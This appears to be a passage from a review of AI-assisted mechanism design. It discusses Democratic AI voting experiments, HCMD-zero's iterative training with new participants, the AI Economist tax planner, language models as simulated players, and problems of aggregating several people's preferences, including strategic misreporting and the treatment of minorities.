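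### The policy it found

The mechanism mostly followed the liberal egalitarian idea of paying people according to the fraction of their endowment they contributed, but it gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. It therefore made up for differences in starting wealth and penalised *free riders*, people who share in the fund without contributing their part. In Koster and colleagues' games, it struck a good balance between the total amount earned and how equally the players shared it.

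With equal endowments, the libertarian rule would be ideal for rational players who knew how it worked, but real players had to find that out. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review that shares several authors with the 2022 paper, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) report that the trained mechanism paid generous contributors more than the libertarian rule would have. They suggest that this helped players learn sooner that contributing was profitable. If they are right, the players learned from the mechanism, much as the robot in assistance games learned from instructive demonstrators.

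Koster and colleagues conclude that the system discovered a human preference for mechanisms that can penalise free riders. The elections give this conclusion only limited support. A simulated vote depends only on the voter's own relative payout, so the system could not have won votes by satisfying a desire to see free riders punished. It must have withheld their payouts because this left more for the others or led people to contribute more. Real voters may also have liked seeing free riders punished, but they may have voted for the mechanism only because it paid them more.

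In a questionnaire after the vote, people's answers about which referee would leave them individually better off best predicted how they had voted. Answers about fairness, cooperation, transparency and the good of the group also predicted votes, but much more weakly. This suggests that people cared most about their own earnings, though some may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

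### What the rational players show

The virtual players would be unnecessary if people simply learned to earn as much as they could. Koster and colleagues tested this by training a second mechanism on *rational players*, which use no data on how people contribute. Each starts with a random level of generosity g and contributes

c = e / (1 + exp(−g))

where e is the endowment. After each round, it adjusts g in the direction that would have raised its own earnings if everyone else had contributed the same as before. The size of the adjustment depends on the player's learning rate, which is also random.

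When endowments were unequal, the mechanism trained on these players paid most of the fund to the three poorer players, who held three of the four votes. When real people played under it, the richer player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everybody. In these games, 57.2% of people preferred the mechanism trained on imitated play. With equal endowments there was no real difference.

This comparison isolates the value of modelling how people play, because the two training runs differed only in their model of contributions. The rational players voted by the same formula as the virtual players, including the slope and the focus on relative payout that came from human pilots. The system trained with the virtual players won about 66% of the votes in (10, 6, 6, 6) and (10, 8, 8, 8) games, but only about 53% in the two more unequal conditions. The model of contributions clearly mattered,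 but the result does not show which human habit the rational players lacked. They were also a narrow kind of rational player, since they looked only one round ahead and ignored how others would react.

In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) had more success with simulated learners of almost the same kind. They trained a mechanism for a similar investment game to maximise the players' total earnings rather than their votes, using no human data. In an inner loop, the simulated players learned for ten steps to respond to a fixed mechanism. An outer loop then adjusted the mechanism according to the players' earnings over all ten steps. When 236 groups of real people played, this mechanism produced higher total earnings than equal, random, libertarian or liberal egalitarian sharing.

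The two results are compatible, because a crude model of people can be enough to beat simple rules even when a more accurate model would do better. The aims also differed, and a mechanism can raise total earnings without being popular. Balaguer and colleagues did not compare their mechanism with one trained on imitated people, and they had to discard 39% of the responses because participants had dropped out. Human data therefore seem to have improved the mechanism in the 2022 elections, but they are not always necessary.

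### Copying contributions without inferring a reward

IRL would use the same records of play to try to infer a reward function for each player. The virtual players are instead policies that copy how people played, without separating what a person wants from how that person chooses.

Suppose a richer player contributes nothing under the liberal egalitarian rule. That player may want as much money as possible, may resent getting back less than they put in, or may not have understood the rule. An IRL method could favour one of these explanations only by assuming something about how the player chooses. The virtual player only has to predict another contribution of 0, which is enough for designing a mechanism as long as the game stays the same.

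This made the problem much more tractable, because the researchers did not have to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward function or work out which equilibrium four people with different rewards would reach. Training a virtual player took less than six hours without specialised hardware. Mistakes in human play also did less damage. If a person was confused, the network copied the resulting behaviour, whereas an observer who assumed noisy rationality might have inferred a preference from it.

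The drawback appears when the game changes. Suppose the fund grows by a factor of 3 rather than 1.6. In the (10, 4, 4, 4) game, if the poorer players contribute everything, a richer player who does the same earns 16.5 coins under the liberal egalitarian rule, compared with 10 for keeping everything. A richer player who wants money would switch from contributing nothing to contributing everything. One who resents receiving a smaller return per coin than the others might still refuse. A correct reward function would predict what each of them does. The virtual players were trained only on games with a factor of 1.6, so their prediction for a factor of 3 would be a guess.

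Tacchetti and colleagues compare the two approaches directly and warn that neither is reliable outside its training data. A model that imitates people can miss a sudden shift from one equilibrium to another, such as when enough people own a telephone that everyone else wants one. For a model that reconstructs people's rewards, there is little evidence about how much people would dislike the alternatives to an equilibrium, because they rarely try them.

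Imitation can still transfer to a new mechanism within the same game. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied a different game, in which a mechanism lends from a shared pool to four players, who decide how much to return. They trained imitators on several hundred games played under simple rules, used them to design a new mechanism, and tested that mechanism and three simple rules on 640 new people. The imitators closely predicted how much the players would earn, how equally, and how long the pool would last, even under the new mechanism. But the imitators from the investment game could not be reused for this one, so the researchers had to record new people and train new networks. A reward function that captured how people weigh money against fairness might have applied to both games.

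### A vote as one step of reward inference

Democratic AI comes closest to IRL in its model of voting. The formula is the noisily rational choice rule for two options, with β = 1.4 and the summed relative payout as the reward. Reward models for language models use the same form. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* treats comparisons between two options and the demonstrations used in IRL as the same kind of evidence, because a demonstration is also a choice, made among all the paths the person could have taken. On this account, a vote is a demonstration with only two possible paths, and interpreting it is a single step of reward inference.

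In IRL, the data determine the weights on a list of features, or the whole reward function. Koster and colleagues instead chose one feature themselves after looking at the pilot data and set the slope at 1.4, though a wide range of other slopes led to similar mechanisms. Training the mechanism therefore never revised the account of what voters want, and it produced a rule for sharing money, not a reward function.

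After the elections, Koster and colleagues did something much closer to IRL. They fitted a weighted sum of three features to the real votes: relative payout, payout in coins, and the group's total contributions. Relative payout was the only feature that reliably predicted votes in all four contests, which were against the three simple rules and the mechanism trained on rational players. In the contests against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules, however, the evidence for payout in coins was even stronger. The Democratic AI mechanism also had an advantage in those two contests that none of the three features explained, which Koster and colleagues attribute to variables missing from the model.

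The chosen feature also leaves out the coins that players keep. For example, a player who receives 10 coins each round and keeps them all under mechanism A earns 100 over ten rounds, with payouts of zero. If they contribute everything under mechanism B and get 8 coins back each round, they earn 80. Their summed relative payout is 0 under A and 8 under B, so the formula predicts a vote for B with near certainty, although B leaves them 20 coins poorer. Such cases were probably rare in the pilots, where the formula predicted votes well. A system trained to win votes could still have learned mechanisms that exploit the error, and the test on real people guards against this.

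It is also unclear what a vote for A refers to. Reward inference needs a *grounding*, which links each option to the behaviour it stands for. The vote model links A to the ten rounds the player has just finished. But the player is choosing a referee for future rounds, and may discount a bad game if the others were slow to understand the rules. A group with an unusually generous richer player will also tend to favour whichever referee it had at the time. This luck averages out over hundreds of groups, so the election results are still valid, but it would matter much more when inferring one person's preferences from one vote.

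### A research method, not a government

Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, describe the method as experimental economics coupled with machine learning and object to the word "democratic". They argue that majority voting is only one part of democracy, which also depends on political leadership, organised groups and public debate. Debate matters for preference inference because people who deliberate may change their minds, and a system that adds up the preferences they already have cannot allow for that. The investment game had no stage at which players discussed the referees. Tacchetti and colleagues accept much of this criticism and call training on votes a limited version of democracy.

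Koster and colleagues state that their results "do not imply support for a form of 'AI government'". They present Democratic AI as a research method for designing mechanisms that people may like, and leave the decision to adopt one to elected representatives. They also acknowledge that a system trained on majority votes could favour a majority at a minority's expense.

In their supplement, the researchers add that people keep some control over the method by choosing which rival mechanisms to test against. That choice strongly affects how successful a mechanism appears. If the researchers had tested theirs only against the strict egalitarian and libertarian rules, it would have won more than 60% of the votes both times, and nobody would have learned that an existing rule was about as popular as theirs when endowments were unequal.

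## Repeating the loop with new people

Koster and colleagues faced two problems in their 2022 experiments. They had to find a strong rival for their mechanism to train against, and their virtual players learned largely from games under simpler rules. Tacchetti and colleagues call the second problem a paradox, because a designer needs a good model of people to train a mechanism but can only learn how people behave under that mechanism by letting them play under it. In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) tackled both problems by starting with an untrained mechanism and repeating the whole process seven times with new people. Their system comes closest to human-AI co-training in this line of research.

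### Voting between two copies

HCMD-zero uses the same investment game. In each training cycle, groups of four play two games of ten rounds and vote for the one they preferred. The mechanism that divides the fund and the players' endowments are the same in both games, so the games differ only because people play differently the second time. Those differences are enough to learn from. For example, if the richer player contributes 5 coins a round in the first game and 8 in the second, the poorer players receive more in the second game and vote for it, which is evidence that people like games of that kind.

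Balaguer and colleagues then fit two models to the data from all the cycles so far. The contribution model works like the earlier virtual players. The vote model lists every player's endowment, contribution and payout in every round, which gives 4 × 3 × 10 = 120 numbers x for each game, and learns a weight for each number:

P(vote for game A) = exp(w · x_A) / [exp(w · x_A) + exp(w · x_B)]

This is noisily rational choice with β absorbed into the weights, so fitting w is a step of reward inference. The votes determine the weights, whereas in 2022 the researchers chose one feature and set its slope themselves. HCMD-zero is therefore closer to IRL than its predecessor, although it still copies contributions without inferring a reward that would explain them.

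The learned weights can correct one fault in the 2022 formula, which ignored the coins that players kept. For the player who earns 100 coins by keeping everything but only 80 by contributing everything, weights of −1 on their own contributions and +1 on their own payouts correctly rank the first game higher, with scores of 0 and −20. But a weighted sum cannot divide a payout by an endowment, so an extra coin counts as much for a player with 10 coins as for a player with 2, although payout relative to endowment had been the best predictor of votes in the 2022 pilots. The sum also can't represent someone who dislikes being richer or poorer than the others, because the weight on another player's payout has the same sign in both cases.

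In the last step of each cycle, the mechanism trains in simulated elections against a copy of itself, so it needs no outside rival. The two copies split the votes evenly on average, but training estimates how the vote would shift if only one copy changed its payouts slightly, then adjusts the network in the direction that wins votes. Balaguer and colleagues made 2,000 adjustments in each cycle before the last and 10,000 in the last. A longer run takes the mechanism further from any rule that people have played under, where the models have to extrapolate. A shorter run avoids this but requires more cycles, and therefore more people.

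Koster and colleagues included a step labelled "Repeat" in their 2022 method and report iterating the procedure. Tacchetti and colleagues, who include five of the HCMD-zero researchers, overstate the difference when they describe the 2022 method as a single pass from human data to a mechanism and present HCMD-zero as the iterative one. HCMD-zero adds the ability to start without simple rules to collect data under or a strong rival to beat.

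### What seven cycles produced

The seven cycles involved 414 groups, or 1,656 people, with 168 to 404 people in each cycle. The study cost about $40,000. Balaguer and colleagues count 1,242 games, about a quarter of the 4,809 used for the 2022 mechanism, though in some of the earlier games random moves replaced those of players who had dropped out.

New participants then gave the finished mechanism 54.3% of their votes against the liberal egalitarian rule (p < 0.06). This result narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, so the paper's claim that people preferred the mechanism is slightly stronger than its evidence. The 2022 mechanism won 54.5% of votes against the same rule. The two mechanisms also ended up with similar policies. When the poorer players had 8 coins and contributed only 2, a richer player who contributed nothing received about 17% of the fund after the fourth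 cycle but 6.1% after the seventh.

That agreement is some evidence that the 2022 policy did not depend on the choice of training rival. It is weaker evidence about what people want in general, because both studies used the same game and similar networks.

The number of people a cycle needs depends on its purpose. Detecting a true preference of 54.3% in a direct election would take about 830 independent votes for an 80% chance of success with a one-tailed test at 0.05, and more if members of a group tend to vote alike. Every cycle was much smaller than that. The cycles could be small because their votes only had to improve models that already had data from earlier cycles, while the elections between successive mechanisms took place in simulation. Balaguer and colleagues stopped when the simulated gains became negligible. However, the same models both trained and judged the mechanisms, so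 a mechanism that exploited an error in the models would have looked like an improvement. The researchers did not vary the size of the cycles to find a minimum, so 168 people were enough in this study but may not be the minimum.

### Why later play was harder to predict

Balaguer and colleagues also tested the models from each cycle on the data from all the others. The models predicted earlier data better than later data, and their predictions got steadily worse the further ahead the cycle was. On contributions from the fourth cycle, the second cycle's model apparently had a 23.3% higher loss than the model refitted to those data, and the third cycle's model had a 13.8% higher loss. Balaguer and colleagues conclude that people's contributions and votes changed as the mechanism changed.

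This is a plausible reading. A model of how people play when free riding pays should fail once a new mechanism makes it costly. People clearly do respond to mechanisms, since contributions in the 2022 experiments fell under equal shares and rose under the libertarian rule. But the declining predictions are a poor measure of that response, because several other things could cause them:

- Each model had trained on the earlier data on which the researchers tested it, so it would predict those data better even if people never changed.
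- The third cycle's model had learned from 169 groups and the second's from 118, and more data usually improves predictions.
- The researchers enlarged the contribution network in the fourth cycle, which may have improved its fit to that cycle's data and made the older models look worse by comparison.
- Every cycle recruited new people, who may have differed from the previous ones.

The first cause cannot explain the whole pattern, because it would produce only one drop, at the first cycle a model had not trained on, and the predictions kept getting worse after that. So either people's response to the mechanism or the mix of people who signed up probably changed between cycles. Researchers could separate these explanations by recruiting people once, assigning them at random to an early or a late mechanism, and testing models of equal size on groups the models had not trained on.

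Even when people really do respond to the mechanism, their preferences or habits may not have changed. A player who always gives more after a good payout will contribute more under a generous mechanism while following the same policy. Balaguer and colleagues describe the contribution model as taking in endowments and contributions, and they don't mention payouts. If the model had no access to payouts, it would represent this player's steady habit as a new one in every cycle.

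The method also requires people to play under unfinished mechanisms. This is harmless in a game for small sums, but Balaguer and colleagues warn that the method works only where such exploration is safe. For real problems, they suggest limiting the possible policies beforehand, for example by starting from a mechanism trained in simulation.

### Earnings are not the same as popularity

Koster and colleagues also repeated the loop in their 2025 study of a shared pool, but they trained the mechanism to maximise the total amount players took home rather than their votes. The pool starts full, at 200 units, and cannot hold more. Any units the four players return grow by 40%.

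If the mechanism hands out the whole pool and everyone keeps two sevenths (about 29%), the pool refills exactly, because the remaining 5/7 × 1.4 = 1. The group then earns about 57 units a round, or nearly 2,300 over the game's 40 rounds. If everyone keeps half, the pool shrinks by 30% a round and the group earns at most 333 units in total. Each player can still gain by keeping more than the others.

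In the first experiment, 40 groups played under each of four rules. Equal sharing usually emptied the pool, and only 5% of games lasted all 40 rounds. Under a rule that shared units in proportion to what each player had last returned, 60% of games lasted, but never with all four players still active. Anyone who returned nothing received nothing, and so had nothing to return in the next round. Under an even mixture of the two rules, 30% of games lasted. Under the trained mechanism, 65% lasted, and more than half of those still had all four players active. Koster and colleagues report that players under the trained mechanism earned about 150% more in total than players under the proportional rule. Earnings were also more equal, with a Gini coefficient (0 means perfect equality) of just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4.

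The mechanism shared generously when the pool was full. When units were scarce, it favoured players who returned more, and typically cut off those who kept too much for one to five rounds before tempting them back with a larger offer. Koster and colleagues turned this into a simple rule that they could explain to players. It shares a fraction w of the pool equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned, with

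w = (pool / 200)^22

At 200 units the whole pool is shared equally. At 190 only 32% is, and at 180 only 10%, so the pool has to be nearly full before players who returned little get much. The researchers chose the exponent using virtual players built without data from this rule. Groups of real people earned about as much under the rule as under the trained mechanism, and their earnings were more equal.

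Koster and colleagues then added 453 groups to the original 537, trained new virtual players on all 990 games, and trained a new mechanism on those players. In a test with 80 groups per rule, groups earned more under the new mechanism than under the simple rule (p < 0.05), but the new mechanism again produced more inequality. Players still preferred the simple rule, rating it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were more willing to play under it again.

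Players may have preferred the simple rule because of the greater equality, or because the instructions clearly described how it worked, while the description of the trained mechanism was deliberately vaguer and gave only its goal. We therefore can't tell whether people would prefer the simple rule if they understood both equally well. Still, the mechanism with the higher earnings can be less popular, which is a reason not to use earnings as a substitute for asking people.

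The last experiment followed the same groups through three games, which HCMD-zero did not do. Total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the trained mechanism (p = 0.005) and fell under the proportional rule (p = 0.016), even though players under that rule had received advice on how to sustain the pool. The mechanism stayed fixed, so only the people adapted between games. If it had been learning from them too, they would have had a reason to influence it. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people who know their behaviour will train a mechanism may try to sway the result, and that these methods do not guarantee protection against this. Participants in HCMD-zero had little to gain from trying, because other people would play under the next version.

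### Simulated workers and a simulated tax planner

Training can also work without human data. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train both a tax planner and the simulated workers it taxes. The workers gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. The planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years and divides the revenue equally among the workers. A worker's reward rises with after-tax income and falls with labour. Zheng and colleagues wrote this reward function themselves, so they trained the planner without inferring preferences.

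Learning was unstable when the planner and the workers learned at the same time. Every change in taxes altered what the workers should do, and unskilled workers who faced high taxes and labour costs could learn to stop working, which gave the planner a misleading signal about its own policy. Tacchetti and colleagues compare the general problem to two pedestrians who collide because both step the same way. If both sides learn at similar speeds, the planner keeps adjusting to behaviour the workers have already abandoned.

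Zheng and colleagues staggered the learning. They introduced labour costs first and taxes later, and kept the taxes highly random so that workers would learn to cope with many tax schedules. The planner began optimising only after about 30 million steps, because it failed to improve if it started too soon. HCMD-zero avoids the problem by keeping the mechanism fixed while people play and the models of people fixed while the mechanism trains.

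In a one-step economy, the planner closely matched the Saez tax, the schedule that economic theory gives as optimal. In the larger simulation with four workers, it beat the Saez tax by more than 8% on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to people with low incomes, and by more than 12% on the product of equality and productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The planner achieved these gains even though high earners learned to move income between years to pay less tax.

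These results hold for workers who maximise the reward the researchers gave them. Zheng and colleagues argue that rationality is a reasonable assumption for taxes, because the stakes are high and people face the same decision repeatedly. Tacchetti and colleagues are less convinced, pointing out that people rely on rules of thumb, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and may respond differently to automated systems than to rules designed by people. They recommend measuring people's preferences and modelling their responses, but note that what people say they want may not match what they do.

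There is little evidence from people. An early preprint, *The AI Economist* (2020), tested a learned tax schedule on paid participants. The schedule was competitive with the Saez tax in balancing equality and productivity, and did better on welfare weighted towards low incomes. Tacchetti and colleagues call the human results "somewhat equivocal". In the 2022 investment game, people preferred the mechanism trained on imitations of human play to the one trained on rational players, which is a further reason for caution.

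### Language models in place of participants

Recruiting people for every cycle takes time and money, so language models are an attractive substitute. *LLM Economist* (2025) already uses them in mechanism design. The models must meet a high standard to replace people, because each time the mechanism is retrained, they have to act under rules that nobody has played under.

Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models predict play under new rules in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*. They built profiles of people from 366 public-goods games, in which players face the same choice between keeping money and contributing to a group fund. A language model then used these profiles to simulate 40 new versions of the game, with changes to features such as group size, the return on contributions, and whether players could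 talk or punish each other. The researchers compared the simulated distribution of group earnings with the distribution from 250 games between new people. On their scale, an uninformed guess scores 0 and a second sample of real people would be expected to score 100.

| Description given to the language model | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −1.0 |
| General-purpose personas (three libraries) | −8.7 to 18.6 |
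| Best single feature from earlier play | 65.5 |
| All available features from earlier play | 62.5 |

The best feature was how sharply a person cut their contributions after others had behaved badly. Its 95% interval was wide, from 37.6 to 68.1, but even the lower end was far above the score without a profile. The improvement came from records of real people playing similar games, so a language model may reduce the number of participants a designer needs, but not to zero. Profiles from a different kind of game did not help consistently and sometimes made predictions worse than using no profile.

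Simulated players may also match people's group earnings without responding to each other as people do. In the public-goods experiment of *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), the language model Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.71 tokens on average, close to the human figure of 18.3. But people punished others more often than they rewarded them, with 1.66 punishments per reward, while every language model tested rewarded more often than it punished, with at most 0.88 punishments per reward. Newer models may behave differently from these older ones. The difference between models and people matters for mechanism design because the mechanisms that people voted for in the investment game relied on withholding money from free riders. A mechanism trained on players that react differently from people could fail with people even if the players' average contributions were right.

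*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) offers a general explanation. It treats a human decision as a rational baseline plus a correction, and proposes that language models compute only the baseline. If so, they would be reliable stand-ins for people only where people already play almost rationally. In the 2022 investment game, that would be when endowments were equal. A language model would add little there, because the mechanism trained on simple rational players did as well as the one trained on imitated people. Na and colleagues' results suggest that a description of past behaviour can supply part of the missing correction. But they tested predictions of play, and did not train a mechanism on the simulated players or ask how those players would vote.

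## Combining the preferences of many people

Even with every housemate's reward function, a robot would still have to decide what to cook for all of them. IRL infers each person's rewards from that person's own behaviour, which doesn't show how their wishes compare with anyone else's.

### Adding rewards without a common scale

An obvious rule is to add up everyone's rewards and pick the option with the highest total. The rewards below come from *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), with dishes in place of its numbered actions.

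| | Roast | Pasta | Curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Ana, tripled | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| New total | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Pasta wins at first, although it is nobody's favourite. If we multiply Ana's rewards by 3, or by any other factor above 2, roast wins instead. We can't tell from Ana's behaviour which scale is right, because it reveals only the product of her rewards and β. This ambiguity was harmless when the robot served only Ana, but now the scale we choose also affects what Ben eats.

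An egalitarian rule, which picks the dish that is best for whoever likes it least, has a similar problem. It chooses pasta with the original numbers. Adding 1 to all of Ana's rewards changes none of her choices, but it makes Ben worse off than Ana whatever they eat, so the rule switches to curry.

We can fix the scale of each person's rewards by convention. In an earlier workshop paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) assume that each person's rewards add up to 1. Another convention sets everyone's worst option to 0 and their best to 1. The two conventions can favor different options. Suppose Ana's rewards are 0.9 for roast, 0.1 for pasta and 0 for curry, and Ben's are 0, 0.55 and 0.45. Each person's rewards add up to 1, and roast has a higher combined total than pasta, 0.9 to 0.65. If we rescale each person's rewards to run from 0 to 1, pasta wins by 1.11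 to 1. The first convention gives Ben less influence because he likes two dishes. Choosing between the conventions is an ethical decision that we can't make just by collecting more data about Ana and Ben.

### When demonstrators compete

A *multi-principal assistance game* is an assistance game in which one robot serves several people. The robot tries to maximise a combination of their rewards, usually the sum. But each person cares only about their own reward, so the game is no longer fully cooperative.

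Part of the difficulty remains even if everyone is honest. If Ana always cooks roast and Ben always cooks curry, the robot never learns that pasta would be a good compromise. The workshop version of *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* considers a robot that watches perfectly rational people and then commits to one option. It proves that the robot loses nothing with one person, but with several it can lose a fixed amount in every later round. In this example it would lose 0.2 per dinner. The robot would learn more from people who sometimes pick their second choice.

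People also have a reason to mislead the robot. Suppose it pools everyone's demonstrations and runs maximum entropy IRL, which matches the average of the demonstrations. Ana wants the robot to clean for 60 minutes a day and Ben wants 20. If both demonstrate what they want, it cleans for 40. If Ana instead cleans for 100 minutes, the average rises to the 60 she wants. Ben can respond by not cleaning at all, but Ana can then clean for 120 minutes and bring the average back to 60. Ana gets the result she wants because she can exaggerate more than Ben, who can't clean for less than zero minutes.

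In general, when N people give demonstrations, a person's best lie is to demonstrate N times their own target minus the sum of the others' demonstrations, or as close to that as possible. Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can find this demonstration in polynomial time, so we can't rely on computational difficulty to prevent manipulation. In the workshop paper's simulated grid world, a person did best by being honest when the two people had similar tastes, and by misleading the robot when their tastes conflicted.

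Voting theory suggests that no way of pooling demonstrations will fix this. Allan Gibbard proved in 1978 that if a voting rule always gives each voter a strategy that is best whatever the others do, it must be a lottery over unattractive rules, each of which either allows only two outcomes or lets a single person decide. Fickinger and colleagues point out that a robot learning from several demonstrators is a voting rule in this sense, with demonstrations as the ballots.

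### Making honesty pay

The theorem assumes that people care only about what the robot does afterwards. Real demonstrations have consequences of their own, since someone who cooks curry to influence the robot also has to eat it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore assume that each person maximises

c × (reward from their own demonstration) + (expected reward from what the robot then does)

where c measures how much the demonstration matters to them. For a single choice with whole-number rewards from 0 to M, honesty is everyone's best strategy under any rule once c is greater than M. A lie costs at least c and can't gain more than M. In a task with several steps, the same argument needs c to exceed the most that the robot's whole sequence of actions could be worth.

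They call such a game *collegial*, because people earn much of the reward through their own work. But this leaves the robot little to do. If rewards go up to 10, Ana has to care more about her own demonstration than about ten dinners cooked by the robot. When two options are almost equally good, a person loses almost nothing by lying, so c has to be even larger. In a simulated grid world, honesty became the best strategy only when c was above 100.

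A smaller c still reduces manipulation. Suppose three housemates vote on dinner, with ties broken at random. Ana's rewards are 0.5 for roast, 0.4 for pasta and 0.1 for curry. One housemate has voted for pasta and the other for curry. If Ana votes honestly for roast, the three-way tie is worth 0.33 to her on average. If she votes for pasta, it wins and she gets 0.4, so she lies. But if she also has to eat whatever she votes for, honesty is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and lying is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she votes honestly. Across all possible rewards that add up to 1, the share open to this kind of manipulation falls from a third to a ninth.

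To find compromises, the robot needs to know more than each person's favourite option. In another mechanism, the robot lets people choose in turn and grants a choice only if that person has not made it before, so impatient people choose options in order of preference. An option scores 1 for each first place, 1/2 for each second place and so on, and its score determines its chance of winning. Half the time, the robot stops early and picks at random.

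For m options, the best possible total reward is at most on the order of √(m log m) times what this mechanism achieves on average. This guarantee covers the worst case, but the mechanism can still do poorly at finding a compromise. With Ana and Ben's original rewards, it picks pasta, the compromise, only 30% of the time, less often than either roast or curry.

### Majority voting and minorities

Democratic AI counts votes to avoid comparing people's reward scales, but this assumes that a mild preference counts as much as a strong one. If two housemates slightly prefer a dish that makes the third ill, the vote still selects that dish.

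Koster and colleagues acknowledge this risk but consider it less acute in the investment game, where disadvantaged players outnumber the advantaged one, as in real income distributions, so the outvoted minority is the richer player.

Their vote formula shows how the problem could become serious. Suppose four players have equal endowments and two mechanisms pay them equally, and then the designer of one mechanism moves payouts from one player to the other three. Taking 2 units of relative payout loses 0.44 of that player's expected vote and gains 0.65 from the others. Taking another 2 units loses only 0.05 more and gains 0.44. Once a player is almost certain to vote against the mechanism, it can take more from them while losing almost no more votes. In the real game, players could respond by contributing less, which gives them some protection that voters elsewhere may not have.

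According to *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), averaging people's preferences gives a minority less than its proportional share of influence, even when everyone is honest. Suppose 70% of people care only about speed and 30% only about safety, and options vary evenly in both. Averaging gives speed a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and the resulting rule picks the option the minority prefers in only about 26% of disagreements. If people exaggerate strategically, the majority gets its way in every disagreement whenever an equilibrium exists, even without collusion. Using the median weight for each feature removes the incentive to lie, but the majority then always wins.

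Choosing one person at random and following their preferences is proportional and gives people no reason to misreport what they want. It is one of the rules that Gibbard's theorem allows. Its drawback is that it never chooses an option that nobody ranks first, such as pasta in the example of Ana and Ben.

Other voting rules protect minorities directly. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) describes a sharp trade-off between majority and minority when each voter can name only one option. Suppose ten people vote on three dishes, and six like curry best while four like it least. Majority rule picks curry. Under a veto rule, everyone votes against their least favourite dish, and the dish with the fewest votes against it wins. Curry gets four votes against it, and the other six votes are split between two dishes, so at least one of those gets three or fewer and curry loses. The paper's rule has voters approve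 their k favourites before the vetoes begin, and changing k shifts the balance between majority and minority.

Tacchetti and other Democratic AI researchers recommend remedies of this sort: choosing the participants carefully, using more sophisticated voting rules, and using machine learning to help with *sortition*, the random selection of representatives. They also hope language models could help people reach agreement by deliberating.

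### Choosing whose feedback counts

Reward models for language models usually pool the comparisons from all raters, as if one person had made them. If raters prefer response A to response B in 60% of comparisons, the model scores A higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. This difference is the same whether every rater chooses A 60% of the time or 60% of raters always choose A and the rest always choose B. The raters may also differ from the people who will use the system.

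*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) describes DemPO, a method for selecting raters. The researchers started with 1,394 raters from PRISM, a public dataset that records people's demographics and their preferences between chatbot responses. They used a lottery to choose a panel of 145 that roughly matched US adults on seven attributes, including age, education and religion. The lottery is designed so that the rater least likely to be chosen has as high a chance as possible.

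A "hard panel" model trains only on the 145 members' comparisons. A "soft panel" model uses everyone's comparisons but weights each rater by their chance π of being chosen. If L is a rater's average training loss and k is the panel size, the two objectives agree on average over the lottery:

E[(1/k) Σ L, over panel members] = (1/k) Σ πL, over all raters

Sana and colleagues trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They evaluated the models against a 75-clause set of principles that about 1,000 US adults had helped to write. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions per clause and ranked the models' answers five times per question. At 8 billion parameters, the hard-panel model beat the model trained on the full pool in 61.8% of comparisons, and the soft-panel model beat it in 52.0%. The order was the same at all three sizes.

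These results support choosing raters carefully, but representativeness probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. The hard and soft panels have the same demographic target, yet one gained far more than the other. Training used each comparison about 20 times for the hard-panel model and twice for the full-pool model, but the hard-panel model stayed ahead when the researchers shortened its training. They trained it on only one panel, so chance may have contributed to its lead. Training on several panels, and on random groups of 145 without quotas, would test this. Only 56 of the 145 members were from the US, and no people judged the answers.

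A representative panel also does not protect minorities from being outvoted. A group with 10% of the seats gets about 10% of the weight, and the model still has to produce one answer when groups disagree. The yardstick can't detect this problem well because a majority of voters chose its principles and minority views were left out, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out.

### Learning what individuals and groups value

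An AI system could learn what each person values instead of pooling people at the start. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) do this in two steps in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They first learn a reward function for each value, such as efficiency or sustainability, from comparisons of how much better one course of action serves that value than another. They assume that everyone roughly agrees on what the values mean. They then apply maximum entropy IRL to each person's behaviour to infer how much weight that person gives to each value.

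The problem of comparing values on different scales also arises within one person's preferences. In one example, a city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability prefers the motorway, by −5.4 to −5.6. If we measure fuel in units twice as large, the sustainability scores halve, and the city route scores higher with the same weights, by −4.6 to −4.8. Saying that efficiency is twice as important as sustainability is therefore meaningful only if the units are specified.

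The researchers tested the method on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers in part of Shanghai's road network. The learned reward functions predicted more than 99% of the firefighters' preferences between courses of action and at least 95% of the drivers'. But the weights inferred for the drivers were sometimes wrong, because fast roads also tend to save fuel. One driver gave sustainability no weight, and the method inferred a weight of 0.15. This error hardly affects predictions of that driver's routes, but adding up such weights could make it appear that a town's residents care about something they ignore. The researchers note that combining people's value systems would require numbers whose sizes are meaningful, not just correct rankings.

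In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) sort people into groups with similar values and learn one set of weights and one policy per group. They use pairwise comparisons instead of demonstrations alone, because demonstrations reveal little about how people rank the options they reject. The algorithm alternates between assigning each person to the best-fitting group and improving the groups' weights, and it continually collects new comparisons as the policies improve.

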